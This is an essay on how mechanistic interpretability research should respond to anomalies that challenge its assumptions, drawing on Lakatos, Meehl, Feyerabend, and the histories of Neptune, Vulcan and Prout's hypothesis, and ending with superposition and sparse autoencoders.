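# How interpretability research should treat anomalies that threaten its core assumptions

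## What interpretability assumes and what would count against it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal mechanisms that cause it. It is needed because nobody writes down the method a network ends up using. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes recovering the network's method as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

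Interpretability research assumes that a network has parts worth finding. Some good results support this assumption, but researchers occasionally find something that does not fit, such as a capable network in which nobody can locate the expected structure. Such a finding is an anomaly, meaning that it conflicts with what the field's assumptions together predict. Because the prediction depends on several assumptions, an anomaly rarely shows which of them is false.

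### Basic terms and tools

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so different sentences produce different activations from the same weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model, with 67 million weights in four layers. The activations at each layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

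A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. If moving the activations one way makes a chatbot refuse requests and moving them the other way makes it comply, researchers call that direction a refusal feature. The definition is disputed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the direction inside the network and sometimes what the direction stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Single neurons, the network's smallest units, make poor features because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron may respond to both legal citations and the colour green. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons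 by letting their directions overlap.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation. The standard example is how a language model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the correct next word is "Anna". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers found some components that detect that a name occurs twice, others that suppress the repeated name, and others that copy the remaining name to the output.

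Researchers use several tools to find such things. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use with ablation, which means removing a component and checking how the model's behavior changes. If the model can no longer finish the sentence about the keys, the component mattered. Patching replaces an activation with one from another source. For example, researchers can copy an activation from a sentence about Paris into a run about Rome and check whether the answer changes from Italy to France.

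A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which few are active at once. Given a list of activations *h*, the SAE computes a much longer list *z* and multiplies it by a matrix *D* to get a reconstruction *Dz*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term punishes inaccurate reconstruction and the second, with a strength λ that the researcher picks, pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Each column of *D* is a direction, and researchers read the latents as features. An SAE on a layer with 1,000 activations might have 8,000 latents, one of which responds mainly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

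### Four levels of assumption

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of a mechanistic description and relies on working assumptions that activations hold the variables of a computation, that circuits combine these variables, and that the whole computation is an algorithm people can at least partly understand. It helps to sort these assumptions by how much each one commits a researcher to.

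1. A capable network has a description of its workings that is shorter than its weights.
2. People can understand that description.
3. The description consists of features that are linear directions, and of circuits that connect them.
4. Present tools find those features.

Each of these can be false while everything before it in the list is true.

#### A short description exists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility. Recording a pendulum's position for an hour produces a long table of numbers, but an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce it. Length matters because we already have a complete account of any network. As *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) puts it, a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

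Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a mathematical reason for doubt. The paper calls an algorithm succinct if its size grows more slowly than the size of the program that implements it, and proves that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get larger. The proof is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one program in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than twenty bits. Seiller concludes that we should not expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm.

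Trained networks are not generic, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data inherit regularities from the world, and that a network which handles unseen cases well must have learned some of them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to expect some compression, but it doesn't establish how much. A network could combine a simple general method with so many memorised facts and exceptions that its shortest accurate description would be nearly as long as the weights.

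Whether a network has a short description also depends on how much error one tolerates, so the claim that it has one is incomplete without a stated precision. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into components, only a few of which should matter for any given input, then searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal would do the most damage. After 20 steps of search, the model's output had shifted by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. After 320 steps, it had shifted by 40.2. The researchers would like a more robust decomposition but do not expect a perfect one, because they think the components treated as inactive really are slightly involved. They still consider a description that drops those components mostly faithful and worth having.

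#### People can understand it

Compression doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no more enlightening. In a more extreme case, a few kilobytes of training script and random seed can regenerate every weight in a toy network, but reading them tells you almost nothing about how the trained network computes its answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which builds a theory of interpretability on description length, acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity, which humans don't have.

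Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A machine may use concepts that humans don't yet understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class", given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

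The authors do not argue that either form is true. They present the principle as a conjecture that the field needs, and they say that a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers consider working on something else. It is hard to see at present what such a case would look like, because they do not define the complexity class or set a limit on "enough time". A defender could say that any incomprehensible model falls outside the class or needs more time.

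The evidence so far is limited but mildly encouraging. Sharkey and colleagues recount how a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as people would, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers did understand the method, though only in retrospect. Mathematicians had known about Fourier transforms for two centuries, so the case shows that people can recognise a familiar idea in an unexpected place, but it does not test whether they could grasp a new one.

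#### It consists of linear features and circuits

Suppose a short, intelligible description exists. It might still not be written in features. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two versions. In the strong version linear features are the best representation of every concept, and any activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

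*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. In the weak version only some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version in the success of probes, in experiments that steer a model by adding a single direction, and in SAEs. They also list counterexamples to the strong one, the modular-addition network among them, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

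One sceptic they cite, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, argued in 2024 against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis adds to strong linearity the claim that each direction has a single meaning people can grasp. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe a network completely, and researchers could check a model for safety by reading the catalogue. Smith thinks that even finding many linear features gives little reason to believe this, and he explains why using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can represent something explicitly, with some part that stands for it, or only tacitly, in how the whole system behaves. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, and then no part of the program holds the reason. A network might likewise use a mix of heuristics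 to move its knights correctly, without any feature for the rule. Some explicit features may also mean nothing on their own. A variable that counts the repetitions of an internal loop has a clear function, but no property of the input corresponds to it, so a researcher who looks only at which texts activate it will not understand it.

In programs such as AlphaZero, the search is ordinary code wrapped around a network, so the chess example shows that a capable system *can* work tacitly, but not that language models do. Smith's argument seriously weakens the idea of a complete catalogue. It matters much less to someone who wants to find and use one particular direction, and Smith accepts the weak version of linearity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a split in the field along roughly this line, between an ambitious camp that hopes for full explanatory theory and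 a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions.

Researchers can also protect the hypothesis by broadening the definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, so curved surfaces qualify as well as straight directions. They sensibly want a definition that doesn't prejudge the answer. But many findings that would refute a claim about linear directions would not refute a claim about features in this broad sense, so readers have to check each time which claim a researcher is defending.

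#### Present tools find them

Finally, the features could exist and the tools could miss them. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or play no causal role, and that circuit-finding methods may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour. SAEs are also a poor test of the theory behind them, because they return a list of directions whatever activations they receive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone who uses an SAE has already committed to the view that features are sparse and linear.

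Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, blame the tools and keep the other assumptions. They object that SAE-like methods describe a network with functions of a different form from the ones it computes, and their own method decomposes the weights instead. They openly assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into separable parts. They also note in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

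Williams and colleagues question most tool-builders' hope of finding the one true decomposition of a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and networks may be similar. If so, two tools could return different features from the same model without either being broken.

### One failure, four explanations

In an invented case, a language model passes university chemistry exams, and a team trains an SAE on one of its middle layers. The team reads the texts that most strongly activate each latent but can make sense of almost none of the latents. Ablating the few it can label changes no exam answers.

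The most obvious explanation is a problem with the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe five main variants, report dictionaries from 2 to 16 times the size of the layer, and give values from 32 to 150 for the number of latents active at once in one popular variant. The team has tried only one combination of these settings, on one layer. But someone who shares Smith's doubts will say that the SAE worked and that the model doesn't represent chemistry as linear directions. A third colleague suspects that the latents are real features and track concepts people have no words for. This is hard to distinguish from the previous diagnosis, because an unlabelled direction looks the same whether it is a real feature without a human name or an artefact of the method. A pessimist can say that there was nothing to find, because the model relies on a huge number of special cases with no shorter description.

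The four assumptions together implied that the tool would find something. It didn't, so at least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Which one the researcher blames depends on what they believed beforehand.

Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect is. Say a researcher is 95% confident that a short description exists, 90% confident that people could understand it if so, 70% confident that it would then consist of linear features, and 50% confident that any given tool would find those. Assume too that a tool finds nothing whenever one of the assumptions fails, and that different tools succeed or fail independently. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each assumption is the first to fail:

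| First assumption to fail | Before the experiment | After one tool finds nothing | After five tools find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description exists | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| People can understand it | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| It consists of linear features | 26% | 37% | 61% |
| The tools find them | 30% | 43% | 4% |
| None | 30% | 0% | 0% |

After one failure, this researcher is right to blame the tool. After five, they can nearly rule that explanation out and should mainly doubt that features are linear. Their doubt about the short description barely rises, and it would stay below 13% even after a thousand failures, because all of those tools look for linear features and would fail if features weren't linear, even if the short description were right. A colleague who started with 50% doubt about the short description would have 59% after the first failure. Both have reasoned correctly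 from the same result, and each still holds roughly their original view.

Other experiments could partly separate the explanations. If the SAE also fails on a network whose mechanism researchers already know, the tool is at fault. If another method finds a curved structure in the activations, and altering it changes the exam answers in the predicted way, that is evidence against the assumption that features are linear. It would count against Explanatory Optimism if a short computer-generated account predicted the model's behaviour on new questions but no chemist could follow it after years of trying.

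The assumption that a short description exists is the hardest to test. Finding one would prove it, but failing to find one proves very little, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object, and someone may still find a better one. In the terms of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, it behaves like a core assumption, which a research programme cannot drop without becoming a different programme. Claims about particular tools are auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers can keep replacing indefinitely without contradicting themselves.

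## How research programmes have absorbed anomalies, and when that was justified

Astronomers and chemists have also had to decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. In several cases we now know which assumption was false, so we can ask when it was reasonable to protect the theory.

To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer has to combine Newton's laws of motion and gravitation with assumptions about the masses and positions of nearby bodies, how the atmosphere bends light, and how the telescope works. If the planet appears somewhere else, any of these could be wrong, just as an error in any of four assumptions could explain the failed SAE experiment.

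The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all our beliefs, arguing that we can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call the combined idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

The thesis means that scientists need a rule for handling inconvenient observations. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) recounts the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that scientists can defend any system at all if they may simply delete such observations.

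### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s it had strayed measurably from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. Some wondered whether gravity works differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated its position from the deviations. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched the part of the sky Le Verrier had specified and found Neptune about one degree from the predicted place.

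A random guess along the planets' path through the sky would come that close about once in 180 tries. Le Verrier made the planet's orbit about a fifth too large and its mass about twice the true value. But astronomers found the planet where he had told them to look, and they had no other reason to look there.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree (Le Verrier's own figure was 38). He proposed that one or more unseen bodies orbited inside Mercury's path. He believed a country doctor who reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for about half a century, particularly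 during solar eclipses, when a planet so close to the Sun should be easier to see. A few reported sightings, but none were confirmed.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the law of gravitation so that the force fell with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This fitted Mercury's orbit, but later work on the Moon's orbit ruled it out. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without an extra planet or an adjustable number.

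Le Verrier had at least as much reason to propose Vulcan as he'd had to propose Neptune. Newton's theory had kept all its successes from before 1846 and added the discovery of Neptune. Both proposals also gave astronomers something specific to look for. So a rescue can be justified when someone proposes it and still turn out to be false. The difference was that astronomers found Neptune when they searched for it and did not find Vulcan. After the searches for Vulcan failed, a defender could still suggest smaller bodies or a cloud of dust, but each revision made the supposed matter harder to detect and gave other astronomers less reason to believe in it.

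An astronomer in 1910 could reasonably give up on Vulcan and keep Newton's theory, because it worked almost everywhere else and nobody had a better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought astronomers were right not to abandon the theory, even though it turned out to be wrong. He accepts unexplained exceptions such as Mercury's orbit as long as scientists go on treating them as real problems.

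### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed anonymously that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, because all atoms are made of hydrogen. Several elements did not fit, most famously chlorine, which weighed about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen. Lakatos recounts that Prout knew about these anomalies and blamed impure samples, so his supporters set out to purify the elements. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. His Swiss colleague Jean de Marignac replied that even if Stas's experiments were perfectly exact, the discrepancies might still come from the imperfections of existing methods.

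Stas's refutation depended on an assumption that he had little reason to question, namely that a sample is pure once it has passed through every known purification procedure. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were averages, but his theories of how to separate the components were wrong. The answer came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's school. Chlorine atoms come in different weights, called isotopes, which behave alike in chemical reactions. About 76% weigh roughly 35 units and 24% roughly 37, and

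0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

So Stas had weighed his chlorine accurately, but it was a mixture that chemical methods could not separate.

Lakatos is too generous to Prout's programme when he concludes that there was never any reason to eliminate it. Isotopes have close to whole-number weights, but they are not exact multiples of hydrogen, since four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7% more than one helium atom. Most nuclei also contain neutrons, so atoms are not simply made of hydrogen. Lakatos himself says that the rescue required "stretching" the concept of a pure element, and he acknowledges that the solution was a side result of a distant research programme. Prout's supporters had waited almost a century for it, and a chemist who left in 1860 to work on something else would have made a sensible choice.

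They did have one good reason to persist. Too many atomic weights fell close to whole numbers. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that chance would produce such close agreement only about one time in a thousand. A chemist could accept that chlorine was a serious problem and still think this pattern needed an explanation.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to draw a general standard from such cases. He argued that scientists should judge a research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core, rather than each theory alone. Newton's laws were the hard core of his programme. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about the number of planets or the reliability of a telescope. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt, a policy Lakatos called the negative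 heuristic. The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for building better models. Newton started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed Sun, then let the Sun move, then added more planets, gave them size, and let them pull on one another. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so their failures taught him little.

Lakatos illustrates how a research programme can absorb anomalies with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling it off course and calculates where that second planet should be. If astronomers cannot find it, he proposes that cosmic dust hides it, and he sends a satellite to detect the dust. If the satellite detects none, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He keeps Newton's theory throughout, but each new version of his explanation includes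 a claim that someone can check.

Such a series of changes is theoretically progressive if each new version has more empirical content than the last, so that it predicts something new. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. Lakatos requires extra content at every step but confirmation only "intermittently", so researchers can persist through a run of failures. A series that falls short of this standard is degenerating. The clearest case is a change that only rewords a theory and predicts nothing new. Lakatos's example is Descartes's followers, who reinterpreted Newton's gravity to fit their picture of the universe as clockwork. Popper also objected to theories that list their exceptions, as in "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones", but Lakatos allows this because every theory has unexplained anomalies.

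In a passage quoted by the astronomy blog Triton Station, Lakatos says a programme stagnates when its theory lags behind the facts and offers only post-hoc explanations. He elsewhere calls this degeneration, so stagnation isn't a third status. A separate label could be useful for a programme whose researchers have offered neither new predictions nor post-hoc explanations for several years, perhaps because there are few of them. Under Lakatos's definitions, that programme is also degenerating because it isn't progressive.

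These tests depend on what counts as a new prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos first required a fact that nobody knew and no rival programme predicted. Edmond Halley met this requirement when he used Newton's theory to predict, correctly, that the comet of 1682 would return around 1758. But astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's perihelion for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it, so under this rule it could not count in his favour. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact should also count if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it.

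Zahar's version leads to a more sensible verdict on Mercury, but applying it requires knowing what the theorist had in mind. Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion, so the explanation was hardly an accidental by-product of his theory. A better reason to be impressed is that general relativity had no free parameter he could adjust to get 43 arcseconds per century. Researchers can check whether a theory has such a parameter without knowing what its author intended.

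To decide which assumption to blame, Lakatos says researchers should try replacing one, then another, then both, and keep the combination that most increases confirmed content. In the invented chemistry case, one group might change the SAE and another might drop the assumption of linear features, and the group whose change led to more successful new predictions would win. But this can take a very long time. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed that his double-slit experiment had decided between the wave and particle theories of light. Lakatos points out that others accepted this only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and its opponents could not match his progress.

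Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, described the same kind of episode in psychological terms. He argued that scientists usually work within a framework, or paradigm, that they do not question. If a puzzle goes unsolved, they blame the person working on it. Occasionally so many people lose confidence in the paradigm that the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may take over. Lakatos, who called such a crisis "a contagious panic", objected that anomalies are always plentiful, so nothing in Kuhn's account makes a crisis rational at one time and irrational at another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn replied that Lakatos had restated Kuhn's own view in different terminology.

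Kuhn and Lakatos disagree about what low morale shows. If half the researchers in a field gave up on it, Kuhn would see the beginnings of a crisis, while Lakatos would first ask whether the field's recent predictions had failed. Everyday research may be less dramatic than either account suggests. A statistician's blog post, *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), describes model building as a long series of small falsifications, in which researchers occasionally move to a new paradigm once the old models become too clumsy.

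### Meehl's schema and track-record rule

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know which theories deserve the kind of defence that Lakatos described. His answer starts with a more detailed account of what a test assumes, which Meehl (2003) writes as

*T* · [*A*ₜ · *C*ₚ · *A*ᵢ · *C*ₙ] → (*O*₁ ⊃ *O*₂)

The dots mean "and", and the symbol ⊃ means "if … then". If everything on the left is true, then anyone who observes *O*₁ will also observe *O*₂. Applied to Uranus, the terms are:

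| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | The theory that researchers want to test | Newton's laws |
| *A*ₜ | Theoretical auxiliaries: other theories that the derivation needs | Astronomers can treat the planets as points with known masses |
| *A*ᵢ | Instrumental auxiliaries: assumptions about the instruments | Telescopes and the atmosphere bend light as expected |
| *C*ₚ | Other things equal: no other factor makes a difference | No unknown body pulls noticeably on Uranus |
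| *C*ₙ | Experimental conditions: researchers did what they reported | Observers wrote down the right times and positions |
| *O*₁ ⊃ *O*₂ | The predicted link between observations | If Uranus is here this year, it will be there in ten years |

Le Verrier kept *T* and gave up *C*ₚ. Prout's supporters blamed *A*ᵢ because they doubted the procedures for purifying samples. In the SAE example about chemistry, someone who suspects that the SAE has too few latents also blames *A*ᵢ.

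*Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) describes several ways to defend a theory against an anomaly. A defender can reject the observation, question the instruments, say that other things were not equal, or replace an auxiliary theory. As a last resort, they can change a peripheral part of the theory itself. Meehl writes that nobody has given clear rules for choosing among these tactics, and he offers only rough guidance. He particularly warns against gerrymandering. If a theory fails for one group of people and its defender introduces a new factor to explain why, the defender must also explain why that factor didn't upset the predictions for the other groups.

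Meehl is firmer about whether to defend a theory at all. Defending it is rational only if it has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record, and does not show clear signs of degeneration. A theory builds this record by correctly predicting things that would be very unlikely if it were false. Meehl calls this Salmon's principle, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If a theory of the weather predicts that it will rain at some point in April, rain in April is no reason to believe the theory. We should be more impressed if it correctly predicts which five days will be rainy, and much more impressed if it also predicts how many millimetres will fall on each.

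The principle also fills a gap in Lakatos's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos considered truth the aim of science but never showed that progressive programmes are more likely to be true. Meehl argues that we should not attribute an orderly pattern of results to "a damn strange coincidence". If a theory repeatedly gets improbable details right, the simplest explanation is that it is at least partly true. Newton's theory turned out to be false, but it was close enough to the truth for astronomers to use it to find Neptune.

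Psychologists rarely get this kind of evidence, according to Meehl, because almost everything in psychology correlates with almost everything else, which he calls the crud factor. In a sample of thousands of people, men and women differed by a statistically significant amount on all but 43 of the 550 items in a standard personality questionnaire, although fewer than a tenth of the items were included with masculinity and femininity in mind. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken tested every pair in another set of variables and found a statistically significant relationship in 92% of cases. One was between boys' preferred shop classes in high school and their branch of the Lutheran church.

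Suppose that a psychologist predicts a positive correlation between two variables. Even if the theory is worthless, the true correlation is probably not zero, because of what is called the crud factor, and it has about an even chance of being positive. A larger sample makes a significant result more likely without making the theory any better. But when a physicist predicts an exact number, a more precise experiment makes an error in the prediction easier to detect. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) argues that the crud factor and nine other problems make the usual literature review in psychology nearly impossible to interpret. A researcher could cite fifty significant results for a theory that had never passed a demanding test.

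### Why a near miss can count for more than a hit

Meehl also proposed a way to put numbers on a theory's record. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formulas:

closeness = 1 − deviation / Spielraum

intolerance = 1 − tolerance / Spielraum

corroboration index = closeness × intolerance

The Spielraum (German for "room to move") is the range of values that were plausible before the experiment. Tolerance is the width of the interval the theory allows. Deviation is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the value falls inside it. A theory scores well if it allows only a narrow interval and the result falls in or near it.

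Imagine a quantity that can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which gives a Spielraum of 2. One theory implies that the value is above 0, and another that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The experiment gives 0.4. By the usual standard the first theory has passed and the second has failed, but the index reverses the order:

| Prediction | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
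| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9 | 0.855 |

The narrow prediction loses 5% of its score for missing and 10% for the range of values it allowed. The wide one loses 50% because it allowed half the scale. The narrow prediction also ranks higher if we compare how likely each result was by chance. If every value from −1 to 1 were equally likely, a prediction of "above 0" would succeed half the time, while a result would fall inside the narrow interval or within 0.1 of it only a fifth of the time.

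Meehl regarded the index as rough and tentative, and it has a serious flaw. In this example, the narrow prediction scores higher than the wide one whatever the result. Even if the experiment had given −1, the narrow prediction would have received 0.405 and the wide one 0.25. Someone with no theory who placed an interval of width 0.2 on the scale at random would average about 0.66 over many experiments with evenly spread results. That is higher than the score of a theory that correctly predicted "above 0" every time. An index therefore means little until it is compared with what a guesser would get from equally narrow predictions. By that comparison, 0.855 is good but not exceptional.

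The choice of Spielraum, the range of possible values a prediction is measured against, also matters a lot. If earlier studies of similar quantities had nearly all found values between 0 and 0.4, a prediction of 0.1 to 0.3 would cover half of that range and carry little risk. A researcher with a stake in the result could make the same prediction look risky by measuring it against the full scale from −1 to 1.

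A theory's record can't be judged well from one result, so Meehl averages the index over a series of experiments and reports the number of experiments alongside the average. Some of the flaws would remain in the average. But using the index encourages people to ask how risky a theory's predictions were and how far off they were, which they cannot learn from a count of significant results.

### Feyerabend's objection

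Neither Lakatos nor Meehl says how long scientists may defend a theory against an anomaly. Copernicus's Sun-centred system, published in 1543, implied that the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody detected such a shift until 1838. If astronomers could reasonably wait nearly three centuries, it is hard to see why supporters of any other theory should give it up after ten or fifty years.

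Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, turned this into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to his essay *Consolations for the Specialist*. If Lakatos's standards require scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes abandon one that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos criticised in Popper. But if scientists may continue with a degenerating programme indefinitely, the standards forbid nothing, and Lakatos's position amounts to Feyerabend's own slogan, "anything goes".

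In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that attempts to explain differences in average IQ between groups by their environments formed a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores had risen massively from one generation to the next, among people whose genes had hardly changed, which gave the environmental programme the better evidence.

Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. His standards measure how a programme is doing at present, and its supporters may continue as long as they openly admit its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Lakatos finds no developed answer to this objection in his letters and considers the problem still open.

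The police comparison seems unfair, though. A student choosing a thesis topic or a foundation choosing what to fund can use an honest appraisal of a research programme without treating it as an order, just as lenders use credit ratings that don't forbid anyone to lend. Lakatos observed that after setbacks most scientists move to programmes where success comes more easily, while a few carry on. This is often a good outcome, because a small group can keep an unlikely idea alive using few resources. But this doesn't fully answer Feyerabend, since somebody must still decide how small the group should be.

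Meehl can answer that the limit depends on a theory's record, not on how much time has passed. Newton's theory had made so many successful risky predictions that the failure to find Vulcan barely damaged it. A theory with only a few vague successes can't withstand many such failures. But this standard disadvantages new theories, which have had no time to build up a record. In 1543, Copernicus's theory had few risky successes. Lakatos wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently. A reasonable compromise is to let people explore a new theory, but ask for a good record before they put substantial resources into defending it or expect others to rely on it.

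Researchers can also set limits for the auxiliary hypotheses instead of the core. Le Verrier could hardly have named a date for abandoning Newton, but he could have said how large Vulcan had to be to explain Mercury's orbit, and how many eclipses astronomers should watch before concluding that it didn't exist. A determined defender of Newton could always have proposed another explanation afterwards, but would have had to state a new test for it, and everyone could have counted the failed tests. Interpretability researchers could defend their own core assumptions in this way, but how much patience they deserve depends partly on whether any of their own risky predictions have already succeeded.

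## Superposition and sparse autoencoders as a rescue of the feature hypothesis

Interpretability researchers have already rescued one of their central assumptions from an anomaly. In the 2010s many of them hoped to read a network neuron by neuron, with each neuron standing for one thing, but they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers kept the idea of features but redefined a feature as a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. In Lakatos's terms, they changed an auxiliary hypothesis to protect the core, which is justified if the change leads to new predictions and some of them come true.

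### From neurons to directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Real image classifiers have some neurons like this, such as ones that detect curves, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Superposition would explain why, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

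A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activations form a point in a plane, and the network needs to store three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow, then replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU).

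| Active features | Stored point | Dot products with A, B, C | Result after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. So the arrangement is only useful if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, two or more of the three are active together on 2.8% of inputs, but this rises to 50% if each is active half the time.

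Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first responds to every feature, and the second responds to B and C. Larger layers have far more room for such overlap, because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and varied how often each feature was zero. When features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

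This showed that training can produce superposition, but the networks were tiny and the researchers had built the sparse features into the data. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. Polysemantic neurons in real networks do not prove superposition either, because a network with fewer features than neurons would also have polysemantic neurons if its features did not align with individual neurons.

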